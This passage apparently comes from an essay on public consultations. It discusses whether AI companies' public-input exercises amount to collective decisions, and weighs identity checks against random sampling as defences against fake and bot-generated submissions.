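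None of these companies had promised to adopt the results. Anthropic used its public principles to train an experimental model, not its commercial one, though the next year it drew on the exercise when it added a principle about disability access to Claude's guidelines. A proceduralist should therefore treat the results as advice, like the responses to a government consultation. They could come closer to a collective decision if a company announced in advance which questions the participants would settle and how their votes would determine the answers. Even then, it would be the participants' decision. To call it the public's decision, the company would also need to explain why the participants were entitled to decide for everyone else.

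### Identity checks and random selection

Checking identities is the most direct way to stop fake submissions. A government could require every respondent to log in with an official account, which would have blocked the comments supporting the 401(k) rule in dead people's names and the millions a student submitted under invented names. But identity checks would not prevent exaggeration or undeclared campaigns.

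Requiring people to prove their identity would also deter some who have good reasons to take part. In 2026 the US Census Bureau consulted on a proposal to exclude undocumented immigrants from the population figures used to divide seats in Congress. Few undocumented immigrants would comment if they first had to identify themselves to the government. An employee who wants to report her company's unsafe practices may stay silent if she has to give her name. In a consultation, unlike an election, people without a vote often have the most useful information.

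Weaker checks exclude fewer people. An agency could email everyone whose name appears on a comment and ask them to confirm it. This would catch many comments filed under other people's names, but not somebody who creates thousands of email accounts. Limiting the number of responses from one internet address would slow a crude bot, but it might also block people who share a connection in a library or student residence. Bot Mutiny quotes Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, who warned that every barrier against bots "also makes it harder for real people to take part".

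Whether strict identity checks are worthwhile depends on how officials plan to use the responses. If they want arguments, they can accept anonymous comments and judge each one on its merits. If they want to know how many people support a proposal, identity checks are not enough, because the people who respond are unlikely to be typical. For example, too few teenagers responded to the vaping consultation, and perfect security would not have changed that.

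Random selection deals with that problem better. If all 10,000 members of an organisation had responded to the British vaping consultation, they would have made up about 26 per cent of the accepted responses. A random sample of 1,000 British adults would probably have included none of them. Neither organising nor using bots would improve anyone's chances of being included, as long as officials drew the names from a reliable list and checked who replied.

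A random sample can still be unrepresentative if many of the people invited refuse. It also leaves out most of those who know or care most about the issue. If one adult in 5,000 runs a vape shop, a sample of 1,000 has about an 82 per cent chance of including no shop owners. Shop owners might be the only people who could explain why a rule would be easy to evade. Those who would lose most from a policy may also fairly object if officials listen only to people chosen by lot.

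Officials can avoid much of this by inviting everyone to submit arguments and evidence, with light checks and no published total, and using a random sample to estimate what the public thinks. People in the sample could read the best submissions before answering, so a shop owner who wasn't selected could still influence them by making a good case.

Doing this for every proposal would cost too much, but most proposals do not need it. Marcum and Paine analysed about 62,000 US rulemaking files with nearly 20 million published comments, and found that a few files attracted very large responses. Journalists and politicians are most likely to quote the totals for those files, and anyone who wants to inflate a total has the most to gain there.
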